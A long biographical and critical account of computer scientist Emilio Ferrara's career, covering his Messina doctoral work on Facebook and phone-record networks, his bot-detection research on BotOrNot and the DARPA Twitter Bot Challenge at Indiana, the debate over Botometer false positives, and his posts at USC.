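# Emilio Ferrara: career from the University of Messina to USC's Information Sciences Institute

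## Messina, Vienna and London: training and doctoral research

Emilio Ferrara is an Italian-American computer scientist and a professor of computer science and communication at the University of Southern California (USC). He is known for research on automated accounts and organized manipulation on social media. He came to the subject by studying Facebook friend lists and police phone records. His USC Annenberg faculty profile lists more than 150 articles on social networks, machine learning and network science.

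A network here is a set of items (nodes) joined by links, such as people joined by friendships or phones joined by calls. Community detection means finding groups of nodes that have many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. A social bot is a social media account that is run wholly or partly by software and acts like a person. Ferrara was already working on networks and communities in Sicily, and he began working on bots after 2012, with Filippo Menczer at Indiana University.

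### Education and advisers

Ferrara earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at the University of Messina. For his master's dissertation, he began designing *Living City*, an online game in which each player is the mayor of a virtual city. *Living City, a Collaborative Browser-based Massively Multiplayer Online Game* (Ferrara, Fiumara and Pagano, 2010) describes the version released to the public. Most browser games of the time set players against each other, but some tasks in *Living City* could not be finished alone. A mayor who needed a service could put it out to tender, and the winning player gained the right to build on that mayor's land.

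The designers also tried to reward planning over long hours at the screen. Each upgrade of a building took the previous stage's time in seconds, raised to a power between 1.04 and 1.06, so a building that first took 90 seconds needed almost an hour and a half for its twelfth and last stage. Almost ten thousand people registered during nearly a year of testing. In a later interview, USC Annenberg's *Emilio Ferrara fuses communications with computer science to track down social media*, Ferrara recalled being less interested in the programming than in how players used the platform and how it changed "the social contract".

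Sources disagree about who supervised Ferrara's doctorate. Ferrara (2011) named one adviser, Giacomo Fiumara, in *Mining and Analyzing Online Social Networks*, his slides for a doctoral workshop in Salzburg that April. Fiumara's *Curriculum vitae et studiorum* also lists Ferrara as his student. Fiumara was a physicist by training who had taught in secondary schools until December 2008, and Ferrara's is the earliest of the four doctoral theses he lists. The entry *Emilio Ferrara* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of academic advisers, omits Fiumara and lists Alessandro Provetti, also of Messina, and Alberto Paccanaro of Royal Holloway, University of London. Fiumara was probably the formal supervisor and shared the supervision with Provetti, who co-wrote the Facebook work.

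Ferrara spent two semesters at Royal Holloway, University of London, studying machine learning with his host, Alberto Paccanaro, and one semester in Georg Gottlob's data mining group at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. PeerJ's author profile, *Emilio Ferrara*, dates his visiting positions only to between 2009 and 2012. Paccanaro had taken his own doctorate at Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Alberto Paccanaro*. The London stay is hard to see in Ferrara's thesis work, since none of the ten papers on his 2011 slides has Paccanaro as a co-author. The Vienna connection is much clearer because three of the ten are with Robert Baumgartner, a specialist in extracting data from web pages, whom the University of Messina's *DE MEO Pasquale* connects with the Vienna company Lixto Software.

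The date is also slightly uncertain. Fiumara puts Ferrara in the 25th yearly intake of the Italian doctorate in one place and in the 24th, with a thesis dated 2011, in another. The genealogy database lists 2012. Both years would fit if he finished the thesis in late 2011 and received the degree some months later, but that is a guess. The database also lists Royal Holloway as a second degree-granting university. This looks doubtful, since Fiumara mentions only Messina, and USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) called him a visiting researcher in London when it announced his arrival in 2015.

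The sources best support mathematics, with a computer science track, as the field of Ferrara's doctorate. Fiumara's CV, hosted by the University of Messina, lists "Matematica (curriculum Informatica)", and ISI's announcement gives the same description in English. The 2011 slides place him in a "PhD School in Mathematics and Computer Science" within the mathematics department. "Computer science" is a fair description of what he studied, and the genealogy database uses it to classify the dissertation's subject. ISI's staff directory page, *Emilio Ferrara*, instead lists "PhD Machine Learning", which seems to describe his later specialty more than the degree.

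### The thesis: collecting and sampling Facebook

The title, *Mining and Analysis of Online Social Networks*, names two tasks, and mining came first. Researchers extract data from web pages with a wrapper, a small program that locates the wanted items on a page. Wrappers break when a site changes its layout. Ferrara and Baumgartner treated each page as a tree of nested elements and compared the old tree with the new one. Each matching element added to a similarity score, but it counted for less if it had more siblings. In the worked example on Ferrara's slides, one element has a weight of one half because it is in a group of two, and the two trees score 3/8. The wrapper could then search for its data in the part of the new page that most resembled the old one.

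The Messina group's main target was Facebook, which did not share its data with researchers, so the group wrote a crawler that logged in, opened a user's friend list, recorded the friends and moved on to the next user. In *Crawling Facebook for Social Network Analysis Purposes*, Catanese, De Meo and colleagues (2011) called this method "privacy-compliant" because the crawler read only friend lists open to any user and they replaced the user IDs with coded ones. They acknowledged that Facebook's terms of use prohibited data mining.

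The group drew two samples of Facebook users in August 2010, each over ten days. One used breadth-first search, which started with a single user and followed links outward to friends, then friends of friends, and so on. For the other, eight crawlers each tried 65,536 random numbers as user IDs. Facebook's IDs were numbers below 2³², about 4.3 billion, and the site had roughly half a billion users, so about one random number in eight belonged to somebody.

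The second method, sampling random IDs, avoids a bias in the first. Following links outward over-represents people with many friends, as an example with six people shows. Anna has four friends, Bruno, Carla, Dario and Elena. Bruno and Carla are also friends with each other, and Elena has one other friend, Franco. The six have two friends each on average. If six short crawls each start from a different person and visit that person and all of their friends, Anna turns up in five crawls, Bruno, Carla and Elena in three each, and Dario and Franco in two each. The average number of friends across all 18 visits is 2.33 instead of 2, because each friendship gives a crawler another way to reach a person. With random IDs, Anna is no more likely to be sampled than Franco, but the resulting sample is fragmented.

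| | Following links | Random IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Users visited | 63,400 | 48,100 |
| People found in their friend lists | 8.21 million | 7.69 million |
| Friendship links | 12.58 million | 7.84 million |
| Average friends per visited user, as published | 396.8 | 326.0 |
| Communities (two methods) | 50,156 and 48,750 | 40,700 and 48,022 |

The random method should have reached about 65,500 users. Catanese and colleagues attributed the 26.6 percent shortfall to privacy settings and concluded that roughly a quarter of Facebook's users hid their friend lists.

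Facebook's server returned at most 400 friends per list, so the published averages undercount the friends of the most popular users. The averages also seem to be miscalculated. Each equals twice the number of links divided by the number of visited users, which would be right if both ends of every link were visited users. In the random sample, almost no links met this condition, because two users picked at random from half a billion are hardly ever friends. The average list in that sample must have held about 163 names, half the published figure. The bias remains after this correction, since the corrected calculation gives an average of at least 198 for the sample that followed links.

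To find communities, Ferrara (2011), in *A large-scale community structure analysis in Facebook*, ran two algorithms on each sample. Label propagation gives every node its own label, then lets each node adopt the label most common among its neighbors until the labels settle. The other algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity, a score that compares the links inside groups with what chance would produce:

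Q = Σ [ lₛ/E − (dₛ/2E)² ]

E is the number of links in the whole network, lₛ the number inside group s, and dₛ the sum of its members' link counts. If Anna, Bruno, Carla and Dario form one group and Elena and Franco the other, five of the six links fall inside a group, a fraction of 0.833. The fraction expected by chance is (9/12)² + (3/12)², or 0.625, so Q is about 0.21. Q is zero when everybody is in a single group.

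The Facebook samples scored far higher, at about 0.69 for the one collected by following links and 0.97 for the random one. Ferrara took this as a sign of well-defined communities. He also found many small communities and few large ones, with short paths between them. When he treated each community in the random sample as a single node, 90 percent of connected pairs were within about five steps of each other.

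The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because the random sample has 7.84 million links among 7.69 million people, so nearly everyone in it has only one link, to a visited user. Such a network splits into clear clusters almost automatically, and many of the "communities" may be little more than one person's friend list. Ferrara had no outside record of real groups to check against, so he compared the two algorithms with each other. Their communities overlapped by an average of 92 percent on the random sample and 73 percent on the link-following sample, where only 2.45 percent of communities were identical. Some basic statistics also differ between the papers. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two friends of the same person are friends themselves, is 0.0789 for the link-following sample in the crawling paper and 0.0188 in the community paper, although both papers give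 the same counts of users and links.

### Phone records and criminal networks

The same group was building a tool for detectives. In 2010, Salvatore Catanese and Fiumara had described a program for viewing phone traffic, and Ferrara's 2011 slides show part of the Facebook network drawn with the group's software, LogAnalysis. Ferrara (2013) applied LogAnalysis to the records that mobile phone companies supply to investigators in *Forensic Analysis of Phone Call Networks*. *Detecting criminal organizations in mobile phone networks* (Ferrara, De Meo and colleagues, 2014), published after he had moved to Indiana, gives the fullest account of the work.

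Each node is a phone, and a link means two phones were in contact by call or message. The paper's main case covers fifteen days of traffic among people whom police suspected of robbery, extortion and drug trafficking. Its 15,845 records reduce to 381 phones and 428 links.

LogAnalysis used two methods to find groups. The first, the Girvan–Newman algorithm, finds the links that bridge groups. It counts how many of the shortest routes between pairs of nodes run along each link, deletes the busiest link, recounts and repeats. Among the six friends, the busiest link is the one between Anna and Elena, which carries all eight routes between Elena and Franco on one side and the other four people on the other. Deleting it splits the network in two. The second method starts with single nodes and merges groups to raise modularity. It is faster than the first, and fast enough for an analyst to adjust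 the result on screen.

Without an analyst's input, the faster method divided the case network into 14 groups, the largest with 84 phones. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledged that this did not match the organization as investigators came to understand it. Modularity methods tend to miss small groups, and both algorithms put each phone in exactly one group even when its owner belongs to two. The researchers therefore let an analyst split or merge groups, check the members against other police information, and run the search again. A time filter showed which links were active before and after a crime.

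The phone with the most traffic had 845 contacts, while the phone on the most shortest routes had only 220. Ferrara and colleagues concluded that the busiest phones belonged to lieutenants and not necessarily to the boss, who gives orders to very few people and lets them pass the orders down. Detectives who went after the busiest number could therefore stop at a lieutenant. By examining the groups and their activity over time, investigators also learned that some clans worked with a degree of autonomy and had the task of committing murders.

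The four researchers also argued in *Visualizing criminal networks reconstructed from mobile phone records* (2014) that removing central members may break up an organization efficiently. All of this comes from their own accounts. The main paper reports one case in detail, with the identities hidden, and does not measure how often the software put a phone in the wrong group or examine whether detectives would have reached the same conclusions without it. It is better evidence that the tool was useful to someone than that it was accurate. The collaboration continued after Ferrara left. The bibliography of *Multilayer Network Analysis* (2021) lists a 2016 article on the resilience of Mafia syndicates by the same four researchers and Santa Agreste.

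Ferrara traces the work he is known for directly to this research. In the interview with USC Annenberg, given after he had joined its faculty, he said that his interest in tools for understanding network manipulation "started with criminal networks", a problem close to his heart as a Sicilian. He said he had realized that many of the techniques could be "repurposed and further developed" to identify other malicious actors online. His publications don't quite follow that order, since his Facebook papers came out before his papers on phone records. But the group had LogAnalysis while he was still a doctoral student, and he was already using it on both kinds of network.

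## Indiana University, 2012 to 2015: the work on detecting social bots

In 2012 Ferrara moved to Indiana University in Bloomington and joined the Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research (CNetS), part of the School of Informatics and Computing. Filippo Menczer, a professor of informatics and computer science, directed the center and worked closely with Alessandro Flammini, an associate professor. Their group was already studying political manipulation on Twitter. In 2011 it had described how bots posted thousands of tweets linking to fake news during the 2010 US midterm elections.

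Sources give Ferrara three different titles at Indiana. His PeerJ author profile lists him as a research assistant professor in the School of Informatics and Computing from 2012 to 2015. The biographical note in *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes him as a former research scientist at the Indiana University Network Science Institute, and other accounts describe him as a postdoctoral fellow. The research assistant professorship and the research scientist post probably overlapped, since Ferrara listed both the school and the institute as his affiliations in *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015). A fellowship would normally come before either post, but no source dates the changes. PeerJ may have applied his most senior title to all three years.

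### DESPIC and the Gezi Park study

Much of the money came from DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to an undated CNetS announcement, *DARPA award*, Flammini and Menczer won a three-year, $2 million grant, with Flammini as lead investigator. The grant number contains a 12, which suggests that the grant began in 2012. Indiana led a team that included the University of Michigan and a Lockheed Martin laboratory.

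The project was called DESPIC, short for "Detecting Early Signature of Persuasion in Information Cascades". It aimed to spot organized campaigns, such as planted rumors or disguised advertisements, before they became indistinguishable from topics that ordinary users had made popular. Early detection is hard because a new campaign has produced few posts and spread through only a small network. The team planned to group tweets into topics as they arrived, then use the tweets' wording, timing and paths of spread together to identify the coordinated topics. It also planned to apply the same techniques to bots.

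Ferrara did a lot of the research, though he was not one of the grant's investigators. He is an author of 12 of the 13 publications listed on CNetS's project page, *Detecting Early Signature of Persuasion in Information Cascades (DESPIC)*, and the first author of four.

One of the 12, *Evolution of Online User Behavior During a Social Upheaval* (2014), has little to do with bots. In it, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues studied Twitter during the 2013 protests over the planned destruction of Gezi Park in Istanbul. From a 10 percent sample of all tweets, they found the 100 hashtags that most often appeared with the main protest hashtag and collected every tweet that used any of them. This gave them 2.36 million tweets from 855,616 users over 27 days.

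They found that influence spread across more users as the protests went on, and that speeches by politicians and police raids changed what people did online. They also grouped Turkish cities by their trending topics. The groups mostly matched the country's regions and politics, but Konya, a religiously conservative city, was grouped with two seaside cities that favored the opposition. The researchers could not explain why. The paper won the best paper award at the 2014 Web Science conference, as Indiana's Observatory on Social Media announced that June.

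### How BotOrNot scored an account

CNetS opened BotOrNot to the public in May 2014 and later renamed it Botometer. The paper *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol et al., 2016) describes the system. Clayton Davis and Onur Varol shared first authorship and Ferrara was third author, so he shares credit for the tool.

When a user entered the name of a Twitter account, BotOrNot requested from Twitter up to 200 of the account's recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets by others that mentioned the account. From these it computed more than 1,000 numerical features in six classes.

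| Class | Examples of what it measures |
|---|---|
| User | Age of the account, length of its name, whether it has a default picture |
| Friends | Typical follower counts of the account's contacts |
| Network | Shape of the networks that retweets, mentions and shared hashtags form |
| Timing | Tweets per hour, gaps between tweets |
| Content | Length of tweets, share of verbs and nouns |
| Sentiment | Happiness of the words, use of emoticons |

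The system had so many features because many of its measurements were distributions. For the gaps between tweets, for example, it recorded the minimum, maximum, median, mean and four other statistics, each as a separate feature.

BotOrNot fed the features to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree checks some of the features in sequence, such as whether the account is less than a month old or mostly retweets, and classifies the account as bot or human. The share of trees that classify it as a bot becomes a score between 0 and 1. BotOrNot had seven such forests, one for each class of features and one for all of them together, so a user could see, for example, that an account's timing looked suspicious but its wording did not.

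BotOrNot's random forest learned its decision rules from labeled examples that came from a team at Texas A&M University. The team had set up Twitter accounts that posted gibberish no human would want to read, and many of the accounts that followed them turned out to be bots. The Indiana researchers used about 15,000 of these bots and 16,000 human accounts, with 5.6 million tweets in total.

Davis and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.95, measured as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Suppose three bots score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three humans score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bot scores higher in eight of the nine possible bot-human pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. The team split the data into ten parts, trained the forest on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated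 this until they had tested on every part, so that they never tested the forest on accounts used to train it.

Davis and colleagues warned that 0.95 probably overstated current performance because the tenth part still came from the same old collection. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*. They took 3,000 active English-language accounts, 300 from each tenth of the range of scores, and had people label them by hand. On these accounts, the original model's AUC fell to 0.85. Bots in the old collection typically scored around 0.9, but the newer ones scored around 0.6, much closer to the scores of human accounts. Adding the new accounts to the training data raised the AUC to 0.94.

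The hand labels were also unreliable, since two annotators looking at the same account agreed 75 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. From these labels and the scores of about 14 million active accounts, Varol and colleagues estimated that between 9 and 15 percent of active English-language accounts were bots. Other researchers later treated the upper estimate as a fact about Twitter.

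### "The Rise of Social Bots"

Ferrara was first and corresponding author of *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014), which made the case that social bots were worth studying. The article describes them as trying to "emulate and possibly alter" people's behavior. The preprint came out two months after BotOrNot, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published the article in 2016.

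The paper argues that false claims were a problem before bots, but that bots can make any claim, true or false, look as if many people endorse it. Ferrara and his colleagues thought people had no defense against this yet. They listed possible harms in elections, emergencies and stock markets, but some of their evidence is thin. For example, they stated as fact that a bot campaign had led trading algorithms to push up the shares of Cynk, a tiny technology company, 200-fold, and cited a news story. Writing alone a year later, Ferrara said only that the episode "seems to be" orchestrated.

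The rest of the article explains why detection is difficult. One approach uses community detection, which Ferrara had already applied to data from Facebook and criminals' phones, to find bots that link mostly to each other. It works only if real people refuse connections from strangers. In an experiment on Facebook, more than 20 percent of users accepted any friend request, and more than 60 percent accepted one from an account with which they shared a contact. On Twitter, following strangers is normal. A bot can therefore surround itself with real people, and a method that judges accounts by their connections will misclassify both bots and real people.

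Another approach is to pay people to judge profiles. When several workers vote on each profile, they almost never mistake a real person for a bot, but this is expensive on a site with hundreds of millions of users and exposes private information to strangers. The remaining approach, used by BotOrNot, is to learn behavior from examples. Bots in the training data retweeted more than people did, wrote fewer tweets of their own and had newer accounts with longer names. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledged that this approach could not catch hacked accounts or "cyborgs", which mix human and automated activity. They recommended combining methods and expected an arms race like the one over spam email that would end only when early detection made deception too expensive.

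In the article, Ferrara and colleagues called false positives, where a detector labels real people as bots, "the worst types of errors". They also reported BotOrNot's AUC of 0.95 as an accuracy "above 95%", but an AUC of 0.95 does not mean that 95 out of 100 labels are right.

### The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge

DARPA tested the teams it was funding in a four-week competition in February and March 2015. According to Subrahmanian and colleagues, the teams had to find "influence bots" that were promoting vaccination and ignore bots with other subjects or the opposite view, which was harder than telling bots from people. Rival groups had built the bots for an earlier contest on Twitter, so the organizers knew exactly which accounts they were. The organizers replayed the recorded data to the teams, with 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets. There were 39 bots among the accounts, but the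 teams did not know the number.

Teams submitted guesses and learned immediately whether each was right. They earned one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found every bot also got a point for each day left in the contest.

| Team | Correct | Wrong | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| USC | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
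| Indiana and Michigan | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

Indiana came third, and one more wrong guess would have tied it with IBM. CNetS lists Ferrara, Flammini, Menczer, Varol and Prashant Shiralkar as its members on the team.

The Indiana team began by looking for profile photos taken from stock image libraries. It then mapped which hashtags appeared together, to separate supporters of vaccination from opponents, and searched for accounts whose 98 features resembled those of bots it had already found. It also ran several classifiers at once and let them compete. Each gave every account a score, and the account with the highest weighted average became the next guess. After the result came back, the team multiplied each classifier's weight by

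e^(x·f)

where x is the feedback on the guess, positive or negative, and f is the score that the classifier had given the account. If x is 1 for a correct guess, a classifier that had scored the bot at 0.9 has its weight multiplied by 2.46, and one that had scored it at 0.2 by only 1.22. Reliable classifiers soon dominate.

All three leading teams found that machine learning alone was not enough, and every team relied on human judgment. This is a problem for a public website that gives an instant score without human review. Bots were also much rarer in the challenge than in BotOrNot's training data, about one account in 180 instead of one in two.

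Kristina Lerman and Aram Galstyan of ISI, who were on USC's second-place team, co-authored the paper on the challenge. Ferrara had joined ISI by the time the paper appeared, but no source connects his move with the challenge.

### The dispute over false positives

Social scientists quickly adopted Botometer. They collected the accounts discussing a topic, ran them through the tool, and reported every account above a chosen score as a bot. Ferrara also relied on it at USC for his study of the 2016 US election.

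Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the third version of the tool on 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. Most were easy cases, such as members of the US Congress, members of the German parliament and openly labeled bots. The AUC was 0.85 for the whole set, but 0.93 for American politicians and bots and 0.77 for German politicians and the same bots.

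Their main point was that a tool can rarely mislabel people and still produce a list of bots that includes many people, because most accounts are human. They resampled the data so that 15 percent of accounts were bots, the top of Indiana's own estimate, and used a cutoff score of 0.76, as a well-known German study had done. Of the accounts above the cutoff, 41 percent were human, and about 80 percent of the bots fell below it. At those rates, in a population of 1,000 accounts with 150 bots, the tool flags about 51 accounts, of which 30 are bots and 21 are people. Those 21 are only 2.5 percent of the 850 humans, but they make up about two-fifths of the flagged accounts.

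When bots are rare, a much larger share of the accounts flagged as bots belong to people. At the same error rates, about eight of the bots and about 170 people would be flagged among the 7,038 accounts in the DARPA challenge. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also found that scores changed over the three months, with 27 percent of the newer labeled bots above the cutoff on some days and below it on others.

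Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined flagged accounts individually. They repeated the German study on followers of political parties, and Botometer put 270,572 of 521,991 accounts above the same cutoff. They examined 109 of these and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and one was a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. They then obtained the list of nearly 198,000 "bots" from a study of vaccine tweets and checked 121 of them. At least 116 were people or organizations with no sign of automation, including pediatricians and a public health officer. The other five were harmless accounts, such as a feed of job openings.

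They also argued that counting bots this way is circular. Classifying an account requires weighing how bot-like it looks against how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. By moving the cutoff, a researcher can get almost any answer. Later versions of Botometer gave a probability that an account is automated, but this assumed that 15 percent of accounts are bots, a figure that came from an earlier version.

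This criticism of the counts looks right, but Gallwitz and Kreil's larger conclusions are less well supported. They said the best guess for the number of bots among the German parties' followers was zero. Finding none in 109 accounts, however, is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.7 percent, or some 7,000 accounts, and they did not check the accounts that Botometer had rated human. They also wrote that they had yet to see one credible malicious social bot. The DARPA challenge at least shows that people could build accounts of the kind they doubted, though for a contest and a benign cause.

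In *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) defended Botometer and accused unnamed critics of picking small sets of accounts that it often misclassified "to undermine the entire field". They admitted that Botometer was less accurate on inactive accounts, languages other than English, and accounts unlike its training data, and said this was why they kept upgrading it. The fourth version used a separate classifier for each kind of bot and reached an AUC of 0.99.

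The 0.99 does not resolve the critics' objection, because it again comes from testing on the collections that supplied the training data. One of these, labeled "kaiser", consists of politicians and bots and seems to be Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's own test set. Yang and colleagues also made a mistake on the point in dispute. They gave the example of a cutoff above which 10 percent of accounts are human and called this "a false positive rate of 10%". The false positive rate is the share of all humans whom the tool flags, which can be far lower, as the 1,000 accounts above show.

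Cresci, Yang and colleagues, including Menczer but not Ferrara, replied more fully in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They objected that Gallwitz and Kreil had condemned a whole field on the evidence of one tool, had tested it on public figures whose staff run their accounts, and had changed their own definition of a bot, for instance by counting automatic news feeds as human. The complaint about definitions has some force, because Botometer's developers count partly automated accounts as bots, but it does little to answer the case of the woman who wrote to Microsoft. The two sides are closer on practical matters than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues recommended checking a sample of the results by hand, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had, and said that bot detection was "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

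### Botometer after Twitter's data closed

By 2022 Botometer was handling about a quarter of a million queries a day and had answered more than half a billion in all, every one of which depended on data from Twitter. In February 2023 Michigan Public (2023) reported that new rules on access to that data could hamper large-scale research. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* describes the present service, Botometer X, as a database of old scores that can also calculate a new score if the user supplies the data, so users can no longer check a new account just by typing in its name.

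Language models have made social bots harder to detect. BotOrNot's content features include counts of verbs and nouns and the length of tweets, and a model that writes like a person will probably produce ordinary values for all of them. Timing and network features may hold up better, though a careful operator can vary those as well. In the final version of *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025), Cresci and colleagues did not measure how well any detector identifies such accounts. They concluded that no technical advance so far had done much against malicious bots in the long run, and noted that generative AI had led some researchers to doubt whether bot detection has a future. One alternative they mention is to look for groups of accounts that act together, rather than ask whether a single account is automated. This is close to DESPIC's original aim.

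## USC from 2015: posts, laboratories, collaborators and honors

By October 2015 Ferrara had left Indiana for USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). He has been at USC since and is now a full professor in its schools of engineering and communication.

### What an ISI post is

ISI is part of USC's Viterbi School of Engineering but is located by the ocean in Marina del Rey, away from the main campus. It started in 1972 with three people and one grant for work on ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. By 2021 it had 56 research grants, more than 400 staff, faculty and students, and research spending of $71.43 million, according to Cohen (2022), in *USC's Information Sciences Institute Celebrates 50 Years of Innovation*. According to an undated USC page, *Information Sciences Institute (ISI)*, it attracts over $100 million a year. Both figures may be right, since one is money spent and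 the other is money attracted, and they may cover different years.

ISI's researchers can teach and work with graduate students in USC's departments, and many of them have two titles. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Research Leadership* lists Luca Luceri, for example, as a Lead Scientist, a rank inside the institute, and as a Research Assistant Professor of Computer Science, a faculty title. Research professors at American universities usually depend on grants for their salaries and do not have tenure. Ferrara began with a research title of this kind, but his present title is Professor of Computer Science and Communication.

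### From research assistant professor to full professor

ISI announced Ferrara's arrival on October 9, 2015, without giving his title. His PeerJ author profile, which seems to date from his first years at the institute, lists him as a computer scientist there. His former center at Indiana, CNetS, described him as a research assistant professor at ISI in a 2016 announcement, *Emilio Ferrara receives Junior Scientific Award at CSS'16*. He probably held the faculty title from the start, because USC Annenberg says he joined the computer science faculty in 2015.

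In 2020 he joined the Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism as an associate professor and kept his position in computer science. He had used computational methods to study society since Messina, and in 2021 he told USC Annenberg that communication offered "a lens to understand the fundamental phenomena that govern our society", while engineering and AI supplied the methods for studying them.

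From the fall of 2020 he taught two graduate courses at Annenberg, COMM 557, "Data Science for Communication and Social Networks", and COMM 647, "Network Society". His Annenberg faculty profile now lists only COMM 557.

He became a full professor in 2022. USC's profiles list the rank but not the date, nor do they show exactly when he moved from the research faculty to the regular faculty. He had probably moved by 2020, when he joined Annenberg as an associate professor, without "research" in his title.

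### His titles in 2026

Many profiles of Ferrara use old names for the place where he works. USC founded a School of Advanced Computing within Viterbi in 2024. On May 5, 2026, it announced a $200 million gift from Mark Stevens, a venture capitalist and Nvidia board member, and his wife, Mary. The school was renamed the USC Mark and Mary Stevens School of Computing and Artificial Intelligence in recognition of the gift, according to USC Today's *USC launches transformational AI initiative* (2026). It is still part of Viterbi and includes the Thomas Lord Department of Computer Science, where Ferrara is a professor, and the Interdisciplinary Data Science Program. ISI is an affiliated institute.

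The longest list of titles for Ferrara is on *Dr. Emilio Ferrara*, a page from ScholarLink, a commercial site for graduate school applicants. USC's own recent pages don't support several of them.

| Title | Support on a 2026 USC page |
|---|---|
| Professor of Computer Science and Communication | Yes |
| Associate Chair of Computer Science | Yes |
| Director of the Interdisciplinary Data Science Program | Yes, but as interim director |
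| Research Team Leader at ISI | Yes |
| Principal Scientist at ISI | No |
| Joint appointment in preventive medicine | No |
| Director of the computer science PhD program | No |

The USC Data Science Program's *Meet Our Leadership & Faculty*, published in February 2026 and updated in March, lists Ferrara as the program's interim director. It also lists him as associate chair and notes that he leads the Applied Data Science program. The Data Science Program's home page still carries a welcome from Yolanda Gil as director. That page is probably out of date, because ISI's leadership list gives Gil a different title, director of "Major Strategic AI and Data Science Initiatives". ScholarLink's word "inaugural" looks wrong, unless it refers to some reorganization of the program. Because the post is interim, someone else may have taken over since March.

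The medical appointment is doubtful. Ferrara's entry in the USC Stevens School of Computing and Artificial Intelligence's *Faculty Directory* mentions only computer science and communication, although the directory lists medical appointments for other people, such as Carl Kesselman's in population and public health sciences. Ferrara may have had an appointment in preventive medicine that has since lapsed.

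The evidence against the title "Principal Scientist" is weaker. ISI's leadership list gives that rank for many of his colleagues but not for him. However, the list also omits his role as a team leader, which ISI confirmed in its *Latest News* in the spring of 2026. ScholarLink seems to place the PhD program inside ISI, although doctoral programs normally belong to departments.

### MINDS, the HUMANS Lab and their funders

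Ferrara leads one or possibly two research groups, as his profiles use different names. His ISI profile lists him as principal investigator (the researcher in charge) of the Machine Intelligence and Data Science (MINDS) group at USC and ISI. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine to which he contributes, says he directs the HUMANS Lab and studies social bots, influence operations, misinformation, and bias and safety in large language models. An influence operation is an organized attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it or that it is coordinated.

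USC does not explain how MINDS and the HUMANS Lab are related. MINDS tends to appear in descriptions of his work at ISI, and the HUMANS Lab in descriptions of his work as a professor with students. The lab could be his own team within a larger MINDS group, or the same people under a newer name. The research topics are consistent with either.

The lab takes undergraduates as well as doctoral students. USC Viterbi's *Meet the Fellows (Cohort 2025)* lists 14 undergraduate researchers, three of them in the HUMANS Lab. One worked on a statistical analysis of politics on X (formerly Twitter), another on the cultural personas of language models, and the third on how political tweets made with and without AI affect public sentiment. The last two projects dealt with generative AI, which hardly figured in Ferrara's work at Indiana.

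He has also gone back to the subject of his thesis. In 2026 the USC Information Sciences Institute's *Research News* announced that he had built a tool for finding communities in very large social, biological and financial networks, which could help scientists spot clusters of disease or fraud. The announcement called it faster and smarter than anything before it, but this is a press office's claim that would need benchmarks against other methods to establish.

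His ISI and Annenberg profiles both list three US military funders (DARPA, the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research) and IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. These funders have an obvious interest in detecting foreign campaigns on social media, which probably helps explain why so much of the groups' work is about manipulation. ScholarLink puts his total funding at over $20 million, but USC's pages do not confirm this.

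### Collaborators at USC

Kristina Lerman was Ferrara's most senior close collaborator at ISI. She trained as a physicist and studies how networks and platforms shape what people see and do. She had been on USC's team in the DARPA challenge, so she and Ferrara had competed against each other before they worked together.

Their largest joint project was COSINE, short for Cognitive Online Simulation of Information Network Environments. Dawson, in *USC ISI to Lead Project to Simulate Dynamics of Online Social Behavior*, describes it as a four-year DARPA project that Ferrara would lead with Lerman, in collaboration with Indiana University and the University of Notre Dame. The announcement is undated but still lists Ferrara as a research assistant professor, which suggests it came out before 2020.

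The COSINE researchers planned to build a virtual laboratory for experiments that nobody could run on real social media users. They would fill it with agents, programs that each stand in for a person and follow rules about how people decide to share information. The rules would draw on psychology, including people's ability to see from another person's perspective. The team would vary the content and emotion of messages, or the agents' biases, and measure how fast information spread from individuals to communities and then to the whole population. They would also introduce "shocks", such as emergencies, and observe how the affected communities reacted.

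Lerman said the simulations would let the team validate its findings from real data, but they could do so only in part. If simulated users behave like real ones, their rules are a possible explanation of the real behavior, though different rules might have produced the same pattern. A simulator that can predict how a message spreads would also be as useful to someone planning a campaign as to someone trying to detect one. ISI's announcement presents the project as a way for leaders and decision-makers to gauge how information reaches audiences, and does not discuss misuse.

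Lerman has since moved to Indiana University, the reverse of Ferrara's move in 2015. According to the Indiana University Luddy School's page *Kristina Lerman*, she joined after 27 years at USC. The directory of USC's Stevens School now lists her as an adjunct research professor, while her old ISI page still lists her as a senior principal scientist.

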